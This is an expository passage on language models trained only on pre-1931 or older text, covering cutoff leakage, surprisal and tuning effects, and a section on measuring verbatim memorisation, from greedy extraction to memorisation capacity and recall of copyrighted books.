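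Chen and colleagues didn't tune any of the eight models, so they could not show what explicit training adds. They cite an earlier experiment in which Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, and the statements matched its accuracy fairly well. That suggests that explicit training works, and that example answers can be enough without ratings from people. Ratings can even make stated confidence less accurate. A 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues also cite, found that the preference data used to tune assistants was biased against hedged answers, and that assistants were reluctant to express uncertainty even when they were wrong.

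## Models trained only on old text

Most of the experiments so far changed part of a model's training data, such as a set of invented biographies or a few thousand example answers. Some researchers have instead replaced the whole pretraining corpus with text from before a certain date, while keeping a standard architecture. If a model's knowledge and style depend on its data, such a model should not know about later events or use later words. Comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on the web is the largest-scale form of counterfactual retraining and the most direct test of this dependence available. The Classical Chinese model, which seldom hedged when it should have, came close to this, but its makers did not date the books in its corpus, as Liu points out in *Lüshi-1840* (2026).

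### talkie and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The corpus contains books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. It ends at 1930 because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

talkie has a "modern twin", a model with the same architecture that was trained with the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a corpus of web pages. The two models did about equally well on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy. talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

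A large enough collection of old books and newspapers therefore seems to teach basic language skills and arithmetic about as well as the web does. Knowledge depends much more on the corpus. But the twins' corpora differ in more than their dates. Web pages and patents cover different subjects, and the old text is full of scanning errors, which Levine and colleagues suspect explain some of the remaining gap. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff.

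All of talkie's training text comes from printed pages, and the software that turns page images into text often misreads them. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "green" appears as "^reen" and the Emerald City as the "Emerald Cit4". In controlled experiments with the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts, which talkie's training text is meant to exclude. Garbling the twin's web text to the same degree would show how much of talkie's deficit comes from transcription errors.

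### Other models with historical cutoffs

The model most comparable to talkie is TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. It has 7.24 billion parameters and uses the Llama 3 architecture. Luo and colleagues trained it on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, going through the corpus about two and a half times. They also built a new tokenizer from the old text so that its vocabulary would contain no modern words.

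Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with training data cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The economic historians who built it include Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who wrote *History LLMs*. Smaller projects include GPT-1900, trained on text from before 1900; Mr. Chatterbox, trained on Victorian British text; and TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875.

Papers from autumn 2026 take the method beyond English. Liu trained a 983-million-parameter model on Classical Chinese books selected as pre-1840 works. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained Polish models of up to 349 million parameters on text from 1800 to 1918. Oxford's Bodleian Libraries began the *BodleianLLM* project in September 2026 and plan to train an open model on the university's digitised collections by August 2027. Levine and colleagues had hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in summer 2026, but it does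 not appear to have come out by early December.

### Surprise around the cutoff

One way to check a cutoff is to give a model descriptions of events from different years and see how well it predicts them. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a loss per token is not comparable between them. Researchers therefore use bits per byte, the total loss on a text divided by the text's length in bytes:

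$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts natural logarithms to bits. An English letter takes one byte, so at 1 bit per byte the model gives each letter a probability of one half on average. Higher values mean the model predicts the text less well.

Luo and colleagues scored 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025, each with its year. For the base models, the averages before and after each cutoff were:

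| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Bits per byte before | Bits per byte after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 |

Under talkie, a 100-byte description of a later event is roughly 100 trillion times less probable (a difference of about 47 bits) than an equally long description of an earlier one. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such drop in probability over the same years, so the later descriptions are not harder to predict in general.

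The historical models' scores begin to climb shortly before the cutoff and keep climbing afterwards, with no jump at the cutoff itself. When Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, talkie's surprisal grew most for events from the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

Liu's experiments help explain the gradual rise. Liu measured the model's surprise on Chinese court annals compiled between 1914 and 1927, and divided each score by a modern model's score on the same passages. The ratio rose from 0.88 for events of the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.31 for the 1850s, so the rise began well before the intended cutoff of 1840. Most of the late material in the training corpus came from official court chronicles. The last of these covered events only up to 1820, because officials did not compile the next set until 1856.

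To test this explanation, Liu trained smaller models with the same architecture on different corpora. For the model trained on the 1840 corpus, surprise relative to the modern model was 1.33 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. When Liu added the later court records, this ratio fell to 1.16, and the two models' scores began to diverge in the 1820s, where the added records start. This comparison is better controlled than the one between talkie and its twin, because the added text is of the same kind as the rest. It also shows that the test measures how well the corpus covers a period, and that this coverage need not end in any particular year.

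New words can also surprise a model, even when the text describes no new events. Kocur put Polish words into matched sentences and found that, for the largest model, surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for words from after 1918 than for older words. At that rate, an eight-byte new word would be about 30 million times less probable than an older word of the same length. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. A description of an event from 1960 usually contains both unfamiliar facts and unfamiliar words, so a rise in bits per byte can't show how much of the surprise comes from each.

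### A modern test in period prose

Old vocabulary affects test scores as well. HellaSwag is a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues first removed questions about modern topics, leaving 5,362 about activities such as cooking and fishing. This hardly changed any model's score. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite questions in old-fashioned prose with period details, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. They used 2,048 of the rewritten questions:

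| Base model | Modern wording | Period prose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Both modern models did worse on the rewritten questions, while TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 did better. The small gain for talkie was not statistically significant. A general change in difficulty would not explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM shrank from 12 points to about one, so most of the original gap came from the language of the test rather than a difference in common sense.

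Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they changed the corpus and kept the tests fixed. Models did better on tests whose word frequencies resembled those of their training text. In both experiments, wording and content changed together to some extent. Claude's version of old prose may also differ from real old prose, which could make the historical models' measured gains too small.

### Python for a model with no computers in its corpus

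Researchers can also use historical models to test how far a model can go beyond its training data. Levine and colleagues tested pairs of historical and modern models, of increasing size, on a standard set of programming problems in Python, a language from the 1990s. The prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A model solved a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct.

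The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, whose web text includes code, but they improved slowly with scale. All their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. For example, one model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

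Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but with 100 attempts the model could also have succeeded by luck. A model that finds the right program once in 100 attempts on average has a 63% chance of getting at least one right. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if most attempts contained the minus sign. But if the model also tried many other single-character changes, the result would be weak evidence that it understands inverse functions.

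Even so, the test suggests that a model can solve some Python problems without having memorised the solutions, which is hard to establish with a modern model. talkie's training data is unlikely to contain any solutions, even in the modern text that was included by accident. Its few successes almost certainly come from the examples in the prompt and from more general skills it learned from old text, such as continuing a pattern with a small change.

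### How tuning multiplied recall

Luo and colleagues also tested the models' knowledge of historical events directly, by describing an event and asking what it was and in what year it happened. Under a relaxed standard, an answer had to give some correct information that wasn't in the question. A strict standard also required the right year. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, graded the answers. The test included only events that Gemini could answer questions about, so it favours events that are well known today.

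| Model | Before the cutoff, strict | Before the cutoff, relaxed | After the cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |

By the strict standard, talkie answered about 21 of 719 questions correctly before tuning and 248 after. Tuning may have taught it how to answer questions about facts it had already learned, or it may have added facts. Levine and colleagues' procedure could have done either. They first fine-tuned talkie on requests and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. Then they used DPO on talkie's own answers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 choosing the better ones, and finally fine-tuned it on conversations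 between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

TypewriterLM is useful here because its tuning restricted the answers much more tightly. If $V(p)$ is the set of words in a source passage $p$ from before 1914, and $A$ is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", then every word of an answer had to belong to

$$V(p) \cup A$$

Any number in the answer also had to appear in the passage. A program discarded answers that broke these rules, though it allowed for some differences in word endings and some scanning errors. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the small set of examples, and a modern language model helped select the examples in both sets, but the answers themselves could hardly introduce modern facts.

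TypewriterLM's relaxed recall more than tripled with only 1,030 such examples. These can't have covered many of the 576 events in its test, so most of the gain probably came from learning to answer. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for facts the model had already stored.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the base version of talkie has more knowledge than its 2.9% score suggests. The base version gave the correct answer the highest probability on 44% of questions about knowledge and inference. The tuned version did so on only 25.1%, perhaps because tuning had lowered the probability of anything that didn't sound like a chat answer. When the two versions wrote their own answers to these questions, the base version scored 20.3 out of 100 and the tuned version 22.6. The twelvefold gap between them in Luo and colleagues'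 test nearly disappears here, so it may be due in large part to how that test presents its questions.

Tuning also made descriptions of events before 1931 harder for talkie to predict, raising its loss from 1.138 to 1.320 bits per byte. If tuning had mainly added knowledge of those events, the loss would more likely have fallen, although the change in style complicates this comparison too.

Tuning may still have given talkie some new knowledge. The encyclopedia entries used in tuning contain facts about the past, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on questions and answers can make stored facts easier to retrieve. Claude could also have introduced facts about earlier events during its conversations with talkie. The low scores on events after 1930 show that talkie learned few later facts, but Claude may have kept to topics that suited talkie's period. Tuning talkie under TypewriterLM's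 rule, with examples that don't mention the tested events, would help distinguish these possibilities.

### How later text gets in

A historical model's knowledge sometimes extends past its stated cutoff, whereas a modern model's tends to stop before it. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus with a classifier that looks for anachronistic word sequences, but it missed some modern documents with wrong dates and some old ones with later introductions and footnotes.

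Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to likely sources. Library catalogues often date a serial by the year it began, so a filter that keeps everything from before 1914 also lets in volumes published much later. The model correctly stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which appears in a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which is mentioned in the corpus in a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a serial that began in 1789.

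The books in Liu's first attempt at a corpus had no publication dates, so a program assigned each one to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It wrongly placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting model was supposed to have no information about anything after 1840, but when Liu gave it the names of imperial reigns up to that date, it continued with the next one, which began in 1851.

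After redating and cleaning the corpus, Liu searched it for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not checked for. The search found at least four books probably written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests of the trained model revealed this material. A model can therefore show a clear rise in surprise around the cutoff even if a fair amount of later text has leaked into its training data.

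Recall tests have a different limitation, because they can detect leaks only in a model that can recall facts. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leakage in Luo and colleagues' test, but by the strict standard it also failed every question about events before its cutoff. It sometimes writes "Digitized by Google", which is evidence of leakage.

Strict filters can remove good sources. Kocur's corpus includes an encyclopedia in which the scanning software had misread the year 1289 as 1989, so a filter based on dates alone could have removed it. Catalogue dates were no more reliable, as they flagged none of 13 scans from a lending collection that holds modern editions.

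### Modern judges

Tuning can give a model modern habits without teaching it modern facts. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie was "speaking in listicles" after reinforcement learning. They attribute such anachronisms to the AI feedback used in training, which fits the evidence that modern assistants learn to write lists mainly in post-training. They hope eventually to use historical base models as judges.

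TypewriterLM's rule keeps modern words out of the answers, but it does not control how the answers arrange old words or which answers a modern judge model picks. The rule seems to have reduced usefulness only slightly. GPT-4o-mini compared the version tuned on 1,030 examples with GPT-1900, which was trained on answers that a modern model wrote without such a rule, and picked TypewriterLM 46.5% of the time. However, TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, and a modern model may not be a good judge of which answer better suits the period.

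It is also hard to measure how much a modern judge changes a model's style. Underwood and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real historical text from text written by language models, then used it to score how human each model's writing looked. talkie scored 32.6 out of 100 before tuning and 32.1 after. By this measure, tuning made almost no difference, and even the base model's writing was recognisably a machine's. The researchers advise against giving the score much weight, because fine-tuning can easily raise it.

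### A partial record of the past

Even a corpus with perfect dates would contain only what people printed, libraries kept and scanners could read. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from the scanned holdings of Harvard Library. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports 983,004 public-domain volumes in that collection. Luo and colleagues kept only books from this collection with high scores for scanning quality, and they note that the result is weighted towards American publications. Published writing also mostly records the experience of elites, as Underwood and colleagues point out.

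Talkie also does not represent 1930 alone, despite its 1930 cutoff. Digital Humanities Now's summary of *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) stresses that the corpus ends at that date but includes earlier texts. Publishing grew over the period, so later decades probably make up more of the corpus. When Underwood and colleagues asked the tuned talkie to write as someone from a particular year, its answers read as if they were written an average of 12.6 years later.

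The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes an answer in which talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, considers a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but also warns of "smouldering animosities" in Europe. Some writers of the time must have said similar things, but one sampled answer can't show how common the view was in print, let alone among people who never published anything.

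Offensive answers need the same caution. The Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor reports in *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) that the researchers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious historical distortions in talkie. Its headline calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist. Printed sources from the period contain plenty of prejudice, so a model that learned from them would probably repeat it. How often the model repeats a prejudice depends on how much of the surviving text expresses it, which is different from the share of people who held it.

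Yakura and colleagues avoid this problem by studying people alive today. They randomly assigned 240 participants to interact with either talkie or GPT-5.5. The interactions included a game in which participants predicted the model's moral judgments. Those who used talkie became less inclined to believe that people in the past were more moral than people today. The choice of model therefore affected the participants, but the two models differ in size and manner as well as training cutoff, so the cutoff may not be the only reason.

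### Asking a modern model to imitate the past

Training a model from scratch on old text is unnecessary if a modern one can imitate the period well enough. Underwood and colleagues tested whether modern models can do this, using 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a setting, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or an Indian historian writing in 1922, and the correct answers come from the texts. Some questions require a missing word or sentence, others a short passage or line of dialogue, and others a fact or inference.

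For models whose probabilities were available, the researchers checked whether the model gave the real answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. This included talkie's modern twin:

| Model | Missing text | Writing a passage | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
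| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

Training on the old corpus roughly doubled the scores on missing text and written passages, with the architecture and computation held fixed. Modern models can do worse than random guessing on these questions because they assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern English than to a right one in the English of 1860. Fine-tuning Qwen on period text removed most of this disadvantage for missing text but did not improve its knowledge score, which again suggests that tuning changes style more readily than knowledge.

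The order reverses when models write their own answers. Claude models judged the content of the answers, using real historical answers as a reference. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0 out of 100 on missing text, 71.4 on writing and 96.1 on knowledge, while the tuned talkie scored 6.3, 32.9 and 22.6. GPT-6 Astra also matched the style of a requested date better, with an average error of 4 years. However, GPT-6 Astra is a much more capable model in general, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training on old text.

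Modern models may have trained on the same books, so their high scores could reflect memorisation. Underwood and colleagues mostly avoided famous works and tested four modern models on 60 passages, each with an unpredictable name removed. The models filled in none of the names correctly in 240 attempts, so word-for-word recall is an unlikely explanation for the high scores, although GPT-6 Astra was not among the four.

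The best imitations still tend towards caricature. Their nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" where real speakers of the time would not, and women become exaggeratedly pious. Other differences are easier to miss. A medical textbook of 1888 calls the beating of the heart's ventricles the "real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model calls it the "primary driver". Both words are old, but the phrase was rare before 1960.

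A convincing answer in the style of 1884 therefore does not show that a model learned only, or even mostly, from old text. This may not matter for a chatbot that gives students an impression of the period, but it matters a great deal for questions about foresight, such as whether a model could have predicted the Second World War from what people had written by 1930. Yakura and colleagues note that telling a modern model to ignore later events does not reliably keep its knowledge of them out of its answers. A historical model is better suited to such questions, provided that its corpus contains nothing written after its cutoff date.

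## Verbatim memorisation and copying

A modern model may imitate an old textbook well because it has stored some of the textbook's sentences. Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. Estimates of how much a model has memorised depend on the measure used, because a model can complete a passage correctly without having trained on it, and it can store a passage that it will almost never write out.

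### Four measures

The usual test for memorisation is greedy completion. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable if it follows some prompt in the training data and the model produces it from that prompt under greedy decoding. If the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. Most researchers now prompt with 50 tokens and check the next 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), and most count only exact matches, so one wrong comma is a failure.

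Chat services usually sample their answers, so a second measure is the probability of sampling the exact continuation. For a passage $z$ with a prompt of $a$ tokens and a continuation of $j$ tokens, it is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} p(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, $p_z$ is about 0.5%, or about one success in 200 attempts. Running the model once over the passage gives every token's probability, so $p_z$ can be calculated without making the attempts.

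These two measures can disagree. Suppose each correct token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.4 and no other token has more. Greedy decoding then reproduces the passage every time, but random sampling would do so about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If instead 49 of the correct tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other has 0.45, while another token at that position has 0.55, greedy decoding always fails but sampling succeeds about 27% of the time.

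Membership inference means trying to tell whether a passage was in the training data, without requiring the model to reproduce it. The simplest method guesses that any passage with a loss below a set cutoff was in the data. Some passages have a low loss just because they are easy to predict, so the method makes many mistakes.

Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that training on a passage makes to the model's performance on it:

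$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{score on } x \mid x \text{ in the data}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score on } x \mid x \text{ left out}]$$

Each average is over many models trained on different selections of the data. This is the only one of the four that directly measures dependence, but it also requires the most computation. Carlini and colleagues rejected it as impractical for large language models because it requires training hundreds or thousands of them. It can also give a low score to a passage the model has memorised. For example, if the corpus contains a thousand copies of a licence, leaving out one copy changes almost nothing.

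### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues used greedy completion to study GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. A random sample of the Pile would have contained few heavily repeated passages, so they chose passages to cover a wide range of lengths and repetition counts. They found three trends, each roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the quantity:

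- A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- Passages that occurred more often in the corpus were more likely to be extractable.
- Longer prompts revealed more. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

The percentages apply to this sample, which has far more repetition than the corpus as a whole. The largest model was estimated to have memorised at least 1% of the whole Pile.

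Larger models also predict unseen text better, which could explain why they completed more passages, even without any memorisation. To check this, the same prompts were tested on GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different web corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-2's success rate also hardly grew with model size, so better general prediction doesn't explain the trend.

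The effect of repetition was harder to isolate, because frequently copied text may also be simpler or more formulaic. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) still lists repetition among the clearest predictors of memorisation, and cites experiments that controlled repetition by deliberately inserting text into the training data.

### Planting passages in a corpus

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers trained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In each pair, one model trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions added. Each added item was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so simpler passages were no more likely to be repeated. To keep these counts accurate, the researchers first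 deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the added items.

More copies led to more memorisation, and the 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the corpus. But the copies were also further apart in the larger corpus, and this comparison can't rule out that they had less effect because the model had more time to forget each one before the next.

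Memorisation also depended on when the added text appeared in training. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the same text was spread over the whole run. Two models trained on the same passages can therefore differ in what they can recite, which is evidence that the data alone does not determine the output.

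The random draw also allows a fair test of membership inference. An earlier benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's cutoff as its seen and unseen texts, and a method could tell many of them apart by the dates they mention. In Hubble, the unseen items are those that chance assigned zero copies. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the table gives the chance that a seen item had a lower loss than an unseen one, where 0.5 is guessing:

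| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 or 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This method can detect almost no trace of a passage that appeared once in the training data. Testing for exact reproduction is even less sensitive. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus had a significantly lower average loss on Wikipedia passages with four copies than on unseen passages, but the exact-match measure showed no difference until there were 16 copies.

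Models also can't always use text they have memorised. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always supplied a missing detail if the prompt included the preceding text. It did much worse if the prompt gave only the person's name, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's model did after training on a single wording of each biography. Training on paraphrases instead of exact copies improved recall from the name alone, at least when there were many paraphrases.

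### What a model could have guessed

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that any claim of memorisation needs a comparison with similar text that the model never trained on. In an extreme case, the prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Repeating a training passage is then not evidence of memorisation, because the model repeats new passages equally well. They found a less obvious case in a published method that searches for a short prompt which makes the model produce a given quotation. The method found such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made long after the model's training ended.

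They turn the comparison into a statistical test. Take $N$ unseen passages of the same kind and length, score them in the same way as the passage $s$, and compute

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages scoring at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

With 99 unseen passages, $s$ must rank ahead of all of them to reach 1%. If $s$ were unseen, it would have only a 1% chance of doing that.

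Short passages are an unreliable test of memorisation. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 correctly wrote the next ten tokens for 7.54% of passages in its training data and 1.84% of passages outside it. So about 24% of the apparent memorisation was text the model could have predicted anyway.

The comparison can also reveal memorisation that sampling could not find in practice. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, a claim of memorisation required a minimum probability of between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, depending on the book. Even at a billion attempts per second, a continuation with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about 30,000 years to appear. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable" for memorised text that a model is nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts.

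The result is reliable only to the extent that the two sets of passages are similar. Wikipedia articles written after a model's cutoff are certainly absent from its training data, but they describe newer events, which may make them harder to predict. The threshold would then be too low, and the test would overestimate memorisation. A passage that fails the test may still be stored in a form that the prompt doesn't elicit.

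When the training data is secret, researchers sometimes rely on indirect signs of memorisation. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to programming tasks and measured how sharply eight code models' answers got worse. They reasoned that a memorised answer depends on the exact wording of the task. The changes had unexpectedly little effect on answers for Defects4J and CVEFixes, two sets of software bugs that many researchers suspect have leaked into training data. This method gives weaker evidence than a comparison with unseen text because, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, a sharp drop in quality can also mean that the model never learned how to do the task.

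### How many bits a model can memorise

Completion tests count memorised passages. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead measures memorisation in bits, so that a model's total capacity can be estimated. This first requires separating memorisation from generalisation, the learning of patterns that also apply to new text. For example, a model that correctly answers "What is $2^{100}$?" may have seen the answer in training or calculated it.

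Their solution relies on compression. A model that gives a text a probability of $p$ can be used to encode it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better prediction means a shorter code. They take a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language and compare two codes for the same text. One uses the reference model alone, and the other uses whichever of the reference and the trained model predicts the text better. The number of bits saved is what they call unintended memorisation:

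$$\text{mem}_U(x) = -\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}$$

Suppose the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a paragraph and the trained model needs 50. The trained model has then memorised 150 bits about that paragraph. If both models can work out $2^{100}$, both need few bits to encode it, and the difference is close to zero. For ordinary text, the measured memorisation depends on the reference model, since a weak one makes general knowledge look like memorisation.

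Random strings avoid this difficulty because they contain no patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits and a string of 64 tokens carries 704 bits. No reference model can encode the string in fewer bits, so any shorter code must come from memorising it.

They then trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorised small sets completely. As the sets grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. They took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised about 25.1 million bits, equivalent to some 35,700 strings. That is a little under 3.7 bits per parameter. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size, which gives the overall estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter,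 though individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorising.

On this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorise

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 28.8 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}$$

That is about 0.002 bits per token for a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The calculation extrapolates from a result for models at least 400 times smaller, and it estimates how much a model could memorise, not how much a real model has memorised.

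The figure is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter because it counts every bit stored from random strings. Their estimate counts only the names and attributes in biographies, although the model also needs parameters for the surrounding sentences. The amount of training probably matters too. Each of 35,700 strings would have appeared about 57,000 times during training, compared with 1,000 times for each fact.

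A model can store whole passages even if its capacity averages only 0.002 bits per training token, because it doesn't have to divide that capacity evenly. Suppose a novel is 100,000 tokens long and a good model that has never seen it needs 3 bits per token to encode it. Storing it word for word takes 300,000 bits, or about a thousandth of 1% of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. A thousand such novels would take up 1%. The next-token loss rewards this use of capacity if the novels, or long quotations from them, appear many times in the corpus.

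Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text with all duplicates removed. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they memorised less about each passage and predicted new text better. When the training set was large enough, they completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so every apparent extraction was due to generalisation. The formula that Morris and colleagues fitted predicts that membership inference will do no better than chance on an average passage from a modern model's corpus, which agrees with Hubble's results for text that appears once. But web corpora contain many duplicates, and the passages that models can recite tend to be the repeated ones.

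### Whole books in open-weight models

Copyright disputes are about particular works, so an average over a corpus is of little use in them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation of 200 individual books in 14 models with downloadable weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta used to train its Llama models. At every tenth character of each book, the researchers gave the model the next 50 tokens and computed $p_z$ for the 50 after that. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

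In randomly chosen passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6%. But it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table compares that book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Each figure is the share of the book's text that falls within at least one continuation of the stated probability:

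| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

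All three models had trained on Books3. For most of the 200 books, as for *Sandman Slim*, almost nothing was extractable from any model. The sample doesn't show how common the exceptions are in Books3 as a whole, because Cooper, Lemley and colleagues chose half the books deliberately, including many popular ones.

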